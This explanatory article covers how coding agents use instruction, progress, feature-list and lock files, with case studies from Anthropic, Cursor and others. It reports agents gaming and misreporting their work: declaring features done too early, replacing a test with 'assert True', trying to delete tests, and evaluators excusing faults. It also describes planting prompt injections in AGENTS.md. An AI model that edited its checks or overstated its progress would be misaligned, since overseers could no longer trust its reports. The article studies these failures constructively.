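# Plain-text files as the coordination layer between coding agents and their human operators

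## What the files are and how a coding agent reads them

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits the files of a software project and runs commands in it to reach a goal a person has set. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. The model only takes in and produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes on the user's request, carries out the edits and commands the model outputs, feeds the results back, and pauses for a person's input where the rules require it.

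A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. During a session, which is one run of the agent, the window fills with the request, file contents and command output. The next session starts with an empty window. Without written notes, a developer who explained the project's unusual build command on Monday would have to explain it again on Tuesday, and an agent halfway through a long job would have no record of what it had finished. Text files carry this information between sessions. People write down what the agent needs, the agent writes down what it did, and the harness gives the model some of that text when a new session begins. People can also read the files to follow the agent's work.

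### Who writes each file, and what obeys it

| Kind of file | Example | Usual writer | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md | People, often starting from an agent's draft | The model reads it and usually complies |
| Task file | A to-do list or a plan | People or agents | The model works through it |
| Progress file | Notes on what a session finished | The agent | The model in the next session |
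| Memory file | MEMORY.md in Claude Code | The agent | The model in later sessions |
| Settings file | settings.json in Claude Code, config.toml in Codex | People, including administrators | The harness executes it |
| Session transcript | A log of messages, commands and edits | The harness | Nothing; people consult it afterwards |

These types of file often overlap in practice. A plan can hold both the tasks and the progress made on them, as does the file described in OpenAI's guide *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*. Memory files are the least familiar type. In sessions on a developer's own machine, Claude Code keeps them by default and decides what to save. Anthropic lists four kinds of notes: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work and deadlines, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker.

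The last column of the table matters most. A line in CLAUDE.md that forbids a command is an instruction for the model to consider. If a settings rule denies the same command, the harness refuses to run it, whatever the model decides. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". Codex has the same distinction. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's Codex users, lists config.toml under hard runtime controls and AGENTS.md under natural-language instructions.

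A file's name does not determine whether the harness enforces its contents. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that an administrator can put instruction text inside a managed settings file, and its example includes a line against pushing changes directly to the main version of a project. The harness gives that line to the model as guidance but does not block the push.

### From the folder to the model

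Take a developer who starts Claude Code in `shop/api`, a folder inside a project called `shop`. The harness searches upward from there, through every folder above, and then arranges what it has found from the broadest file to the most specific:

1. The organisation's CLAUDE.md, if an administrator has installed one on the machine.
2. The developer's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to every project.
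3. The project's own files from the top down, so `shop/CLAUDE.md` comes before `shop/api/CLAUDE.md`. Within each folder, a private CLAUDE.local.md follows the shared file.

Claude Code joins all of these files together. It loads instruction files in folders below `shop/api` only when the model opens or edits another file there. A CLAUDE.md can also import other files by naming them, and those can import further ones, up to four steps deep. The first time a project's file imports something from outside the working folder, Claude Code asks the developer for approval because, according to Anthropic, other people can commit files to a shared project. The harness also strips certain comments before loading, so maintainers can leave each other notes in CLAUDE.md that the model does not receive at the start.

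Since version 2.1.277, released in September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md. By default, it does so only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it; the personal and organisation-wide files do not count. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, their agent stops reading the shared instructions unless they also change a setting. Two colleagues using Claude Code on the same project can therefore have different instructions.

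Codex, by contrast, first reads one global file from the developer's home folder, then reads files from the project root down to the working folder, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* defines the default root as the folder that contains `.git`, where the version-control program Git keeps its records. Codex accepts at most one instruction file per folder, so if a folder holds both AGENTS.override.md and AGENTS.md, it uses only AGENTS.override.md.

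That override is a true replacement, but precedence between files is otherwise less strict. According to the format's official site, AGENTS.md, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence and the user's chat messages override everything. But Codex implements the first rule by placing the closer file later in the combined text, and Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. The model therefore has to resolve conflicts as it reads. Products also differ in which files they load. *agents md*, a third-party guide, reports that GitHub Copilot uses only the nearest AGENTS.md and ignores those in parent folders. The guide's details need checking, because the size limit it gives for Codex contradicts OpenAI's documentation, but the general point that products differ has better support. Steve Kearns of the foundation that now looks after the format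 advises projects with nested files to test each agent they rely on (Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*).

Size limits can cut instructions off. Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 English words. It reads from the top folder down, so it leaves out the files closest to the work. At launch, Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full if it is no larger than 4 MiB and skips it otherwise. Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because the model follows long files less reliably. Files that load later from subfolders are limited to 40,000 characters for a model with a context window of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a file is longer, the model gets the beginning and a note telling it to read the rest. A new session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory index, MEMORY.md.

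The model already has a lot of text in its context when the user's first message arrives. *Context Construction and System Prompt*, a third-party study of Claude Code's source code, lists the system prompt (the product maker's standing description of the model's role and tools), a snapshot of the project's Git state, the layers of CLAUDE.md and the memory index. According to Anthropic's documentation, CLAUDE.md reaches the model in a separate user message after the system prompt. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* adds that the harness does not re-read the file on each turn. A mid-session edit takes effect when the developer opens the file through the memory command, when the harness condenses a long conversation and reloads the file from disk, or, failing either, in the next session.

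The form matters because developers train models to give the system prompt and the user more authority than tool output, which is whatever comes back when the agent opens a file, runs a command or fetches a web page. Models are supposed to treat tool output as information. An instruction file, however, counts as input from the user. Claude Code introduces these files with a sentence that tells the model to be sure to adhere to them, as quoted in *CLAUDE.md*, a chapter from another third-party reading of the source code. The same words in a document the agent opened would arrive as tool output and should carry less weight.

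The model can still confuse instructions with information. *Claude Code Prompt Anatomy* (2026) points out that tool results also travel in messages with the user's role. (The same post says CLAUDE.md is re-read with every message, which Anthropic's help page contradicts.) The model has to rely on the harness's markings and its own training to tell instructions from information. Attackers exploit this with prompt injection: they plant text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. An order hidden in a web page works only if the model mistakes information for a command, but the same order in AGENTS.md can work without that mistake, because the harness presents the file as the project's own guidance.

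### How AGENTS.md spread

At first each product had its own file name. Claude Code looked for CLAUDE.md, Copilot for copilot-instructions.md, and the code editor Cursor for .cursorrules, so a team that used several of them had to keep several copies of the same advice consistent. AGENTS.md grew out of Codex, which needed a predictable place to find a project's conventions, build steps and testing requirements. OpenAI released the format in August 2025 and gave it on 9 December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation that OpenAI set up with Anthropic and the payments company Block. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted the format and named Cursor, Devin, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot among the products that read the file. The format's own site gives the same figure, which does not cover private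 company code.

Anthropic was slower to support the format than to support the foundation. In *Feature Request*, a user named DylanLIiii had asked for AGENTS.md support in Claude Code because other products were converging on the format and CLAUDE.md felt too specific to one product. For a long time, the official answer was a workaround, a CLAUDE.md file whose only line imports AGENTS.md. Anthropic added direct support on 18 September 2026, more than a year after the format's release.

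Two days later, Sarajčić (2026) objected in *I don't want AGENTS.md* that agents with different jobs should not receive the same instructions, because a reviewing agent that reads the builder's guidance inherits the builder's way of seeing the problem. Nested files do not solve this because they divide instructions by folder, not by role. The objection hardly matters for a developer with a single agent, but it does for teams that run several. Sarajčić also argues that a shared file name does not standardise how products interpret the file, and the differences in loading described above support this.

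### Why plain text

AGENTS.md is an ordinary Markdown file with no required fields. Markdown is plain text with simple symbols for headings and lists, so a person can open the file in any editor and a model can read it without conversion. Any vendor can support it with little work, and this portability between products was OpenAI's main argument for a common format.

Plain text also works well with Git, the program most software projects use to track their history. A folder under Git's control is called a repository. Each time a developer saves a step, called a commit, Git stores the new version with a date, a name and a short description. Anyone can then view a diff, a line-by-line display of what changed between two versions. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a very small diff from a real instruction file, in which the command agents were told to use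 to install the project changed from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. On sites such as GitHub, contributors submit changes as pull requests, and a maintainer can read the diff before accepting them. Changes to an agent's instructions can go through the same review as changes to the code.

The official site describes the file as a README for agents, after the introductory document most projects write for people. Anthropic compares CLAUDE.md to the briefing a new teammate gets on the first morning. The file is a contract only in a weak sense. It sets out terms in advance that both sides can look up, and Kearns wants it to state what must be true before a change counts as complete. But nothing forces the model to follow those terms, and Kearns adds that the file should not be the only safeguard against an agent making an invalid change.

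### What developers put in them

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conducted the largest survey of real files. They started from a list of repositories to which coding agents had contributed, kept those with at least five GitHub stars, and searched the top folder of each. They found 2,303 instruction files in 1,925 repositories: 922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for Copilot. The sample excludes nested files and private projects.

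The median CLAUDE.md had 485 words and the median Copilot file 535, against about 335 for AGENTS.md. Individual files varied widely, from one with 21 lines in three sections to another with 329 lines in 74 sections. Most files scored as "difficult" or "fairly difficult" on a standard readability formula, but that result deserves little weight because the scores barely correlated with a person's ratings of 100 of the files, and some of the files with the worst scores gave the fullest account of how the project fits together.

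The researchers sorted a sample of 332 files by hand into 16 categories. Testing instructions were the most common, appearing in 75.9% of files, followed by details of how to write the code (70.8%), architecture (68.1%), the development process (65.1%) and how to build and run the software (63.0%). About a quarter defined the agent's own role or behaviour. Security appeared in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%, which the researchers interpreted as a lack of guardrails. That may be too pessimistic for some projects, because the survey counted only what the files mention, and a team that checks security automatically has less reason to write about it.

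A good entry covers something the agent would otherwise get wrong. Kearns gives the example of Kubo, an open-source project written in the Go programming language. Its AGENTS.md specifies `make build` instead of Go's usual build command, because the project's own script supplies settings that the build needs. An experienced Go programmer could make the same error. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether instruction files improve an agent's results overall.

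The files also change often. Between 59% and 67% of them, depending on the product, went through more than one commit, typically about a day apart for Claude Code and Codex and three days apart for Copilot. They mostly grow. Of 100 later commits that the researchers examined, 66 added instructions and 32 reworded existing ones, while deletions were much rarer. A file that keeps gaining lines and seldom loses any will eventually be longer than the advice to keep it short allows, and stale instructions, which no longer match the project, can easily remain in it.

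### Legibility and tampering

Legibility is how far a person can tell from the files what agents were told, what they did and why. It requires more than a readable file, because the agent's software may not load it. This happened within a week of Claude Code adding support for AGENTS.md. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, put an AGENTS.md containing a made-up password-like word into an otherwise empty folder and asked Claude Code for the word. When telemetry (the reporting of usage data to the vendor) was off, Claude Code skipped the file without warning. The feature depended on a switch that Claude Code fetched from Anthropic's servers, and turning telemetry off blocked the fetch. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code*, reproduced the fault for a German trade publication.

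Anyone who opened such a repository would have concluded that the agent had received its instructions, when it had not. Checking the list of loaded files could also mislead, because before Claude Code version 2.1.280 the commands that show the list left out an AGENTS.md even when Claude had read it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the fix for telemetry came in version 2.1.281. To know what an agent was told, a person needs both the file and a record that the harness loaded it. Claude Code now shows this record in its context and memory commands, and Codex writes it to a log.

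Tampering is a change to a file by a person or agent without the authority to make it. Suppose a project's CLAUDE.md requires running the full test suite before every commit, and an agent that cannot get one test to pass deletes the requirement. If Git tracks the file, the diff shows the deleted line. A comparable change to the agent's memory leaves no diff, because Claude Code keeps memory files in the developer's home folder, outside the repository and on one machine only. The developer can open these files, and the harness marks many of them with the time of the last change, but it offers no earlier version for comparison. The personal CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md have the same weakness, since developers deliberately keep both out of the shared project.

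## How Anthropic's feature list and progress file carry work between sessions

In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Justin Young describes how a task file and a progress file can carry work between sessions when a job is too big for one.

Young's example is a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Given only a one-line request, even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short in two ways. First, the agent tried to build the whole application at once, ran out of context in the middle of a feature and left it half-finished and undocumented. The next session had to guess what had happened and spend its time getting the basic application to run again. The harness already used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary, but the summaries did not always make clear what to do next. Second, later in a project, a new session found some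 working features, mistook them for the whole job and declared it finished.

Anthropic's solution was to have the agent list every required feature before building any. The first session, which the company calls the initializer agent, writes a script that starts the application (`init.sh`), a progress file (`claude-progress.txt`) and a task file (`feature_list.json`), then makes the first Git commit. For the claude.ai copy, the task file listed more than 200 features, all marked as failing, so a feature that every session overlooks still counts as unfinished. Later sessions, which Anthropic calls coding agents, each take one feature from the list. The two "agents" use the same system prompt and tools, and only the opening request differs.

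The model turns a single sentence from the person into a list of 200 requirements. A person can read and correct the list before work starts, but the method does not require this.

### One feature, from failing to passing

One entry in the list concerns the button that starts a new chat. It has four fields:

| Field | Content in this entry | May a coding agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | Functional | No |
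| `description` | The button opens a fresh conversation | No |
| `steps` | Five actions and checks to carry out in the browser | No |
| `passes` | `false` | Yes, after testing |

In a session that will work on this entry, the agent first confirms which folder it is in. It reads the progress file, the feature list and the recent Git history, then starts the application with `init.sh`. Before writing any code, it uses Puppeteer, a program that lets software operate a web browser, to check that it can start a chat, send a message and get a reply. If an earlier session left the application broken, the agent repairs it first, since a new feature would probably make the problem worse.

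The agent then chooses the most important feature that still fails, such as the new-chat button. It writes the code and goes through the five steps: open the main screen, click the button, confirm that a new conversation exists, look for the welcome message, and find the conversation in the sidebar. If the first four succeed but the sidebar stays empty, the feature still fails, even though the button appears to work. Once all five succeed, the agent changes `false` to `true` in the feature list, which leaves one fewer failing feature for the next session. It then commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

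The browser checks matter because, without explicit instructions to use them, Claude tended to mark features as complete too early. It ran small code tests or sent requests straight to the server without noticing that the feature did not work for a user. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement with browser tools but gives no figures. Claude still could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

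The procedure is slow. According to the instructions in *autonomous coding*, a packaged copy of Anthropic's example code, each later session takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

### What belongs in the progress file

Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) calls failed approaches the most important entries in a progress file, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. The feature list records what works and Git's history records how the code changed, so neither is likely to mention an approach that an agent abandoned before committing anything. For example, a useful note names a numerical method that could not handle a set of equations, explains why and names its replacement. The guide also recommends recording the current status, completed tasks, known limitations and the accuracy reached at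 each stage.

Its example is a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude Opus 4.6 built it over a few days and several restarts, and the program's results came within one percent of those from CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. It is unclear how much the notes contributed, because the agent could also check its work against CLASS throughout.

People can redirect a run already under way by editing a file. In the guide's example, a hook (a script that the harness runs automatically at set points) fetches the latest version of the shared repository and passes any new text in a file such as STEERING.md to the model. Colleagues, and anyone else who can push to that repository, can then change the agent's direction without logging in to the machine it runs on.

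### Why the list is in JSON

After some experimentation, Anthropic's engineers settled on JSON, a structured data format in which each value has a named field, because the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. They did not publish how often this happened with either format. One plausible explanation for the difference is that Markdown resembles ordinary prose, which models often reword, while a JSON entry resembles data.

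This choice leaves the agent able to rewrite the standard it is judged by. It could delete an awkward feature, or drop the sidebar check from the new-chat entry, and the file would still be valid JSON. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk on their work in Anthropic's Applied AI team, acknowledge that the format does not prevent destructive edits. The protection for the other fields is a line in the prompt that calls it "unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

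*Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) recommends writing the completion criteria in an external file so that the agent "can't quietly redefine done mid-run". That claim is too strong if the agent can edit the file.

Developers have seen agents tamper with tests in this way. In *Respect the Spec*, ezyang describes how Claude Sonnet, after failing to fix a test, replaced its contents with `assert True`, a check that always succeeds. In *That time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer whose agent had tried to remove the tests thought that blocking edits to test files would be counterproductive, and had found that rules beginning with "don't" or "never" worked badly. The developer instead added a line to CLAUDE.md saying that only reducing test coverage is worse than a failing test, and the problem did not recur. Anthropic's line is closer to the prohibitions this developer had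 found ineffective, although one person's experience cannot establish which wording works better.

The feature list's format helps a person who reviews the diff. A proper session changes one word, from `false` to `true`, so any other altered line stands out. The diff cannot show whether that change was justified, so the reviewer has to judge how far to trust the agent's account of the tests.

Anthropic has since published example code that enforces part of the rule. According to SourcePulse's *cwc-long-running-agents*, hooks in the code stop an agent from recording success without observable evidence, and a separate agent with a clean context window reviews the work. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained event demo, so it shows that enforcement is possible but not how reliable it is in practice.

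### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley introduced a simpler method, the "Ralph Wiggum" technique, in July 2025, four months before Young's post. It is named after a character in *The Simpsons*. *Ralph Wiggum as a Software Engineer* (2026) reproduces its basic form, a single line of shell script. The script sends the file PROMPT.md to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, then starts a fresh session with the same file, and repeats this until someone stops it. Each session builds on what the last one left in the project folder.

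Huntley calls the technique "deterministically bad in an undeterministic world". The agent's mistakes recur in recognisable patterns, so a person can edit the prompt to prevent them. In *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley also discusses how to avoid compaction, which a loop of fresh sessions does not need. In Huntley's version, a person writes and revises the standing instructions, whereas Anthropic's initializer writes the requirements.

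A bare loop has no record of which tasks remain. Osmani outlines a fuller version with a task list (`prd.json`) and a progress file. The script picks an unfinished task, calls the agent, runs the tests, adds the result to the progress file and marks the task as done, failed or blocked. The agent no longer controls the equivalent of the `passes` field, provided it cannot edit the tests or the list while it works.

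Anthropic's Ralph plugin for Claude Code, by contrast, keeps a single session going with compaction, and a hook sends the agent back to work when it tries to stop, according to Prabaker and Wilson. The loop ends after a maximum number of rounds or when the agent outputs an agreed phrase. In the example from Anthropic's scientific guide, the limit is 20 rounds and the phrase is "DONE", which the agent should output only once its results are accurate to 0.1%. The repeated prompts help keep the agent from stopping early, but the agent still decides when it has met the target.

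### Planner, generator and evaluator

In Anthropic's 2025 design, one agent built a feature, tested it and marked it as passing. Anthropic separated these jobs in *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026). Prithvi Rajasekaran, the Anthropic Labs engineering lead who did the work (InfoQ, *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*, 2026), had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person would call it mediocre. A separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own output.

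The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical decisions, because an early mistake would affect everything built afterwards. Prabaker and Wilson say the older initializer had this weakness, since its list of hundreds of features could commit later sessions to bad design decisions. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint, the evaluator operates the running application through Playwright, another browser-automation program, and grades the result.

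The agents communicate through files on disk. One writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or in a new one. Before a sprint, they use this exchange to settle a "sprint contract", a written agreement on what will count as done:

1. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it.
2. The evaluator looks for excessive scope, weak tests and missing cases, and writes its objections.
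3. The two revise the text until they agree.
4. The generator writes the code, and the evaluator tests it against the contract.

The contract for one sprint, on the level editor of a video game maker, contained 27 criteria. The evaluator also graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of what to fix.

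These contracts are in Markdown, the format Anthropic had rejected for the feature list. Markdown makes sense here because both sides are supposed to revise the text. They negotiate the contract, so the generator can no longer decide alone what counts as done, but no person has to approve it either. The contract is only as demanding as the evaluator, and in early runs the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran had to spend several rounds reading its logs, finding judgments that a person would dispute, and rewriting its prompt. The team also tried giving the evaluator the generator's working record but preferred a structured handoff, because the generator's mistaken confidence could carry over to the evaluator along with its reasoning.

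The video-game maker was the main comparison. A single agent produced a plausible-looking editor, but in play mode the characters did not respond to the keyboard. From the same one-sentence request, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the three agents built a program whose games a person could play, with some faults, such as a wall too high to jump in one level. Prabaker and Wilson put the three-agent run at about six hours and $200. Rajasekaran describes it as more than 20 times as expensive as the single-agent run, which would put the single-agent run below $10. One example with such unequal budgets is not enough to tell how much of the improvement came from the written contract and how much from the extra work.

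### What stronger models made unnecessary

Rajasekaran argues that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. After a drastically simplified design failed to match the original's performance, Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time.

| | November 2025 | 2026, with Opus 4.5 | 2026, with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
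| Sessions | A fresh one for each feature | One continuous session with compaction | One continuous session with compaction |
| Unit of work | One feature | One sprint | The whole build |
| Definition of done | Feature list | Specification and sprint contracts | Specification |
| Who tests the work | The agent that built it | Evaluator, after each sprint | Evaluator, after the build |
| Where shared records live | Files | Files | Files |

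Fresh sessions had been necessary because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had largely stopped doing this. (Prabaker places the change one model later, at Opus 4.6.) Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without sprints, so there was no longer a need for a contract before each sprint. The planner stayed because the generator attempted too little without it. The evaluator became optional because it wasted money on tasks the model handled reliably, though it was still useful on harder ones.

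Rajasekaran tested the simplified design by asking for a music-production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. After the first build, the evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline, although the specification called for it. In the second round, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. The finished program could arrange and mix a short song. The music was poor, and the evaluator could do little to improve it because Claude could not hear the result.

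## How many agents divide tasks through lock files, status files and databases

In the designs above, only one agent wrote at a time. When many agents work at once, two can pick the same task, or one can overwrite another's version of a file. The usual remedy is a lock, a marker that reserves a task or file for one agent until that agent removes it. Of three large projects from 2026, one recorded agents' claims in a separate text file for each task, one in a single status file for the whole team, and one in a database.

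### One file per task: the C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. Each agent ran in a loop like Huntley's. The agent began each session in a fresh container (an isolated environment) with its own copy of the repository, and pushed finished work to a shared copy. No agent was in charge, and the agents could not message each other.

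They divided the work through a folder called `current_tasks/`. To claim a task, an agent adds a text file such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, and it deletes the file when the work is done. Suppose agents A and B start from the same version of the project and both want that task:

1. A adds the file, commits it and pushes the commit to the shared repository.
2. B adds a file with the same name, commits it and pushes. Git rejects the push because the shared repository now contains a commit that B's copy lacks. As Diversion's *30 vs 300* explains, whoever pushes second must first pull the other's changes. (Diversion sells a competitor to Git.)
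3. B pulls A's commit. Git finds two different files under one name and reports a conflict.
4. B sees that A has the task, withdraws its own claim and picks another.

The merge conflict in step 3 acts as the lock, not the rejected push. If B had claimed a different task, Git would still have rejected the push, but B could then have pulled A's commit without a conflict and pushed again. The conflict happens only if the two files differ. If both contained only the word "claimed", Git would merge them silently and both agents could go ahead, so each claim needs something unique, such as the agent's name. Step 4 depends on the model. Git only makes the second agent deal with the conflict, which the agent could resolve in its own favour, although Carlini writes that Git forces it to pick a different task.

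Collisions are more likely among agents than among people. Carlini's agents mostly took the "next most obvious" problem, and agents built on the same model tend to pick the same one. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their Git branches the same name.

The scheme worked while there were plenty of separate tasks. At first each agent took a different failing test. When 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile. But when they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Locks can divide work among agents only if there are several tasks to choose from, and a single lock on the kernel would have left 15 of them with nothing to do.

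Carlini solved the problem with a new test script. It randomly chose most of the kernel's files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had compiled. If it failed, the script could compile more of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together required another technique.

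The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, although for one of them it relies on GCC for an early stage of the start-up code. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are turned off.

### One file for everyone: Cursor's experiments

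Cursor, the company behind the code editor, also began with agents of equal rank. Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) how the agents shared a single status file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it.

Some agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, some crashed while holding it, and some tried to take a lock they already had. Others changed the file without taking the lock, so the harness evidently did not enforce it. Even when locking worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Lin's longer account from February, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting did not help.

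If each agent must hold a shared lock for a third of the time its task takes, the team can finish at most three tasks in the time one agent needs for one. Once the team reaches that limit, adding agents only lengthens the queue for the lock.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents both read version 7 and the first saves a change, creating version 8, the second gets an error when it tries to save and has to read version 8 before trying again. Git applies much the same rule to pushes, so Carlini's agents had worked this way all along. They also had a separate file for each task, so claims on different tasks never touched the same text.

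The new rule was simpler and more robust, but the agents were still confused at times. They avoided difficult work in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for a feature from start to finish. They could keep making changes for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy.

Cursor needed several attempts to find a hierarchy that worked. The first had a planner, an executor that led the work, workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue. It solved many coordination problems but could only go as fast as its slowest worker. The next version combined planning and leading in one agent, which had too many jobs. It paused at random, did the work itself instead of delegating, and declared the project finished too early.

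In the final design, planners write no code. A root planner is responsible for the whole request, divides it into tasks, and can hand part of it to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task and works in its own copy of the repository, without contact with other workers. When it finishes, it writes a handoff covering what it did, any concerns and any departures from the task. The harness delivers the handoff to the planner that requested the work. Workers no longer have to update a shared status file.

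Cursor made two other changes to keep agents from waiting. It dropped an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors, because a single typo could halt the whole team while many agents tried to fix it. Cursor accepted a small, steady rate of errors, with the idea of a final clean-up before release. At its peak the system made about 1,000 commits an hour. Over about a week it wrote a web browser of more than a million lines, which Cursor expected to have faults and never intended for outside use.

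### A database for 1,000 agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) reports that a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify.

It was Anthropic's second such proof. For the first, published in September, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The team solved this by moving to Prove2Me, a platform whose shared graph links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on. Each statement and each proof also had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the platform also kept a plain-language description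 of every statement, which helped agents find and reuse earlier results.

The November experiment ran without Prove2Me or the researcher. The agents received 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 smaller results from the first proof. The prompt named one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers. It told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and left the rest of the organisation to the agents.

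A single shared machine reached its limit at about 100 agents. The researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs of that size because memory, disk space or processor capacity ran out. This hardware limit depends on the machine and the job. Cursor ran several hundred agents on one large machine, where disk traffic became the main constraint because so many were compiling code at once. Anthropic instead gave each of the 1,000 agents its own small virtual machine. These agents had no common disk, so they needed another way to share their work.

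Martin and colleagues give three reasons for choosing an SQL database, Postgres. It offers general tools for organising information, its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents, and Claude can already use it. A transaction is a set of changes that the database makes completely or not at all. To claim a task, for example, an agent can send one command that enters its name only if the owner field is empty. If two agents send the command together, the database processes one first, and the other fails because the field is already filled. The database holds its own lock for a fraction of a second, so agents don't have to release one, and there are no merge conflicts for the model to interpret. If an agent crashed, though, its name would stay in the field until someone cleared it.

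The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. The Lean files and plans stayed in Git. Each agent had its own branch and submitted its proofs to the shared main version, where an automatic grader checked them.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used roughly 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first project, and its proof was a little under 2 million lines, a seventh as long as the first. These savings are weak evidence that the database helped, because the second team also had a newer model, many more agents and those 47 results to start from.

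### Between a text file and a database

Beads, a task tracker that the programmer Steve Yegge built for coding agents, moved from one kind of storage to another. jedi.be's *Trust, Accountability & AI Coding Swarms* (2026), a published conversation with Claude, describes it as a Git-backed issue tracker that records which tasks depend on others and lists those that are not blocked. Its task names, such as bd-a1b2, prevent collisions when agents create tasks separately. With ordinary numbering, two agents could each create a task 12 and discover the clash only when they merged their work.

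Beads originally kept each task as a line of JSON in a file under Git, with a local database for fast searches. It later moved to Dolt, an SQL database with commits, branches and diffs like Git's. *Coding agent swarms* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, mentions Beads as the lasting record of work in Gas Town, a system for running large numbers of agents. Thoughtworks rates such swarms "Caution".

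Files and databases can overlap. SQLite, a widely used database, stores everything in one file and allows one writer at a time. Agent Swarm, a product for running teams of agents, kept all its data in a single SQLite file until November 2026, then copied 24 million rows to Postgres, according to its *SQLite to PostgreSQL in 6 Days* (2026).

Locks on ordinary files can also work, at least when they cover only a few operations. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes a two-hour session in which 79 helper agents worked in the same folder. Two locks queued the writes that could collide. Each lock was a folder. The command that creates a folder fails if the folder already exists, so only one agent can succeed and the others have to wait.

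Git protects itself in a similar way. *Agent native version control* points out that if two agents commit in one folder at the same moment, one gets an error because Git's own lock file already exists. This lock does not make a shared folder safe, however. An earlier post in rulestack's series describes a helper agent that wrote 25 posts into the project folder, which the main session then erased with one Git command.

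### Did the text files fail?

| | C compiler | Cursor's first team design | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Where claims are stored | One text file per task, in Git | One status file | Postgres |
| Two agents write at once | Git rejects the later push | The later agent waits for the lock | The database processes them in order |
| Who divides the work | Each agent chooses | Each agent chooses | The lead assigns parts |
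| Main obstacle | One bug stopped everyone | Waiting, then avoidance of hard tasks | Machine capacity |

The projects differed in model, task and organisation as well as team size, so these cases cannot establish whether text files stop working as teams grow.

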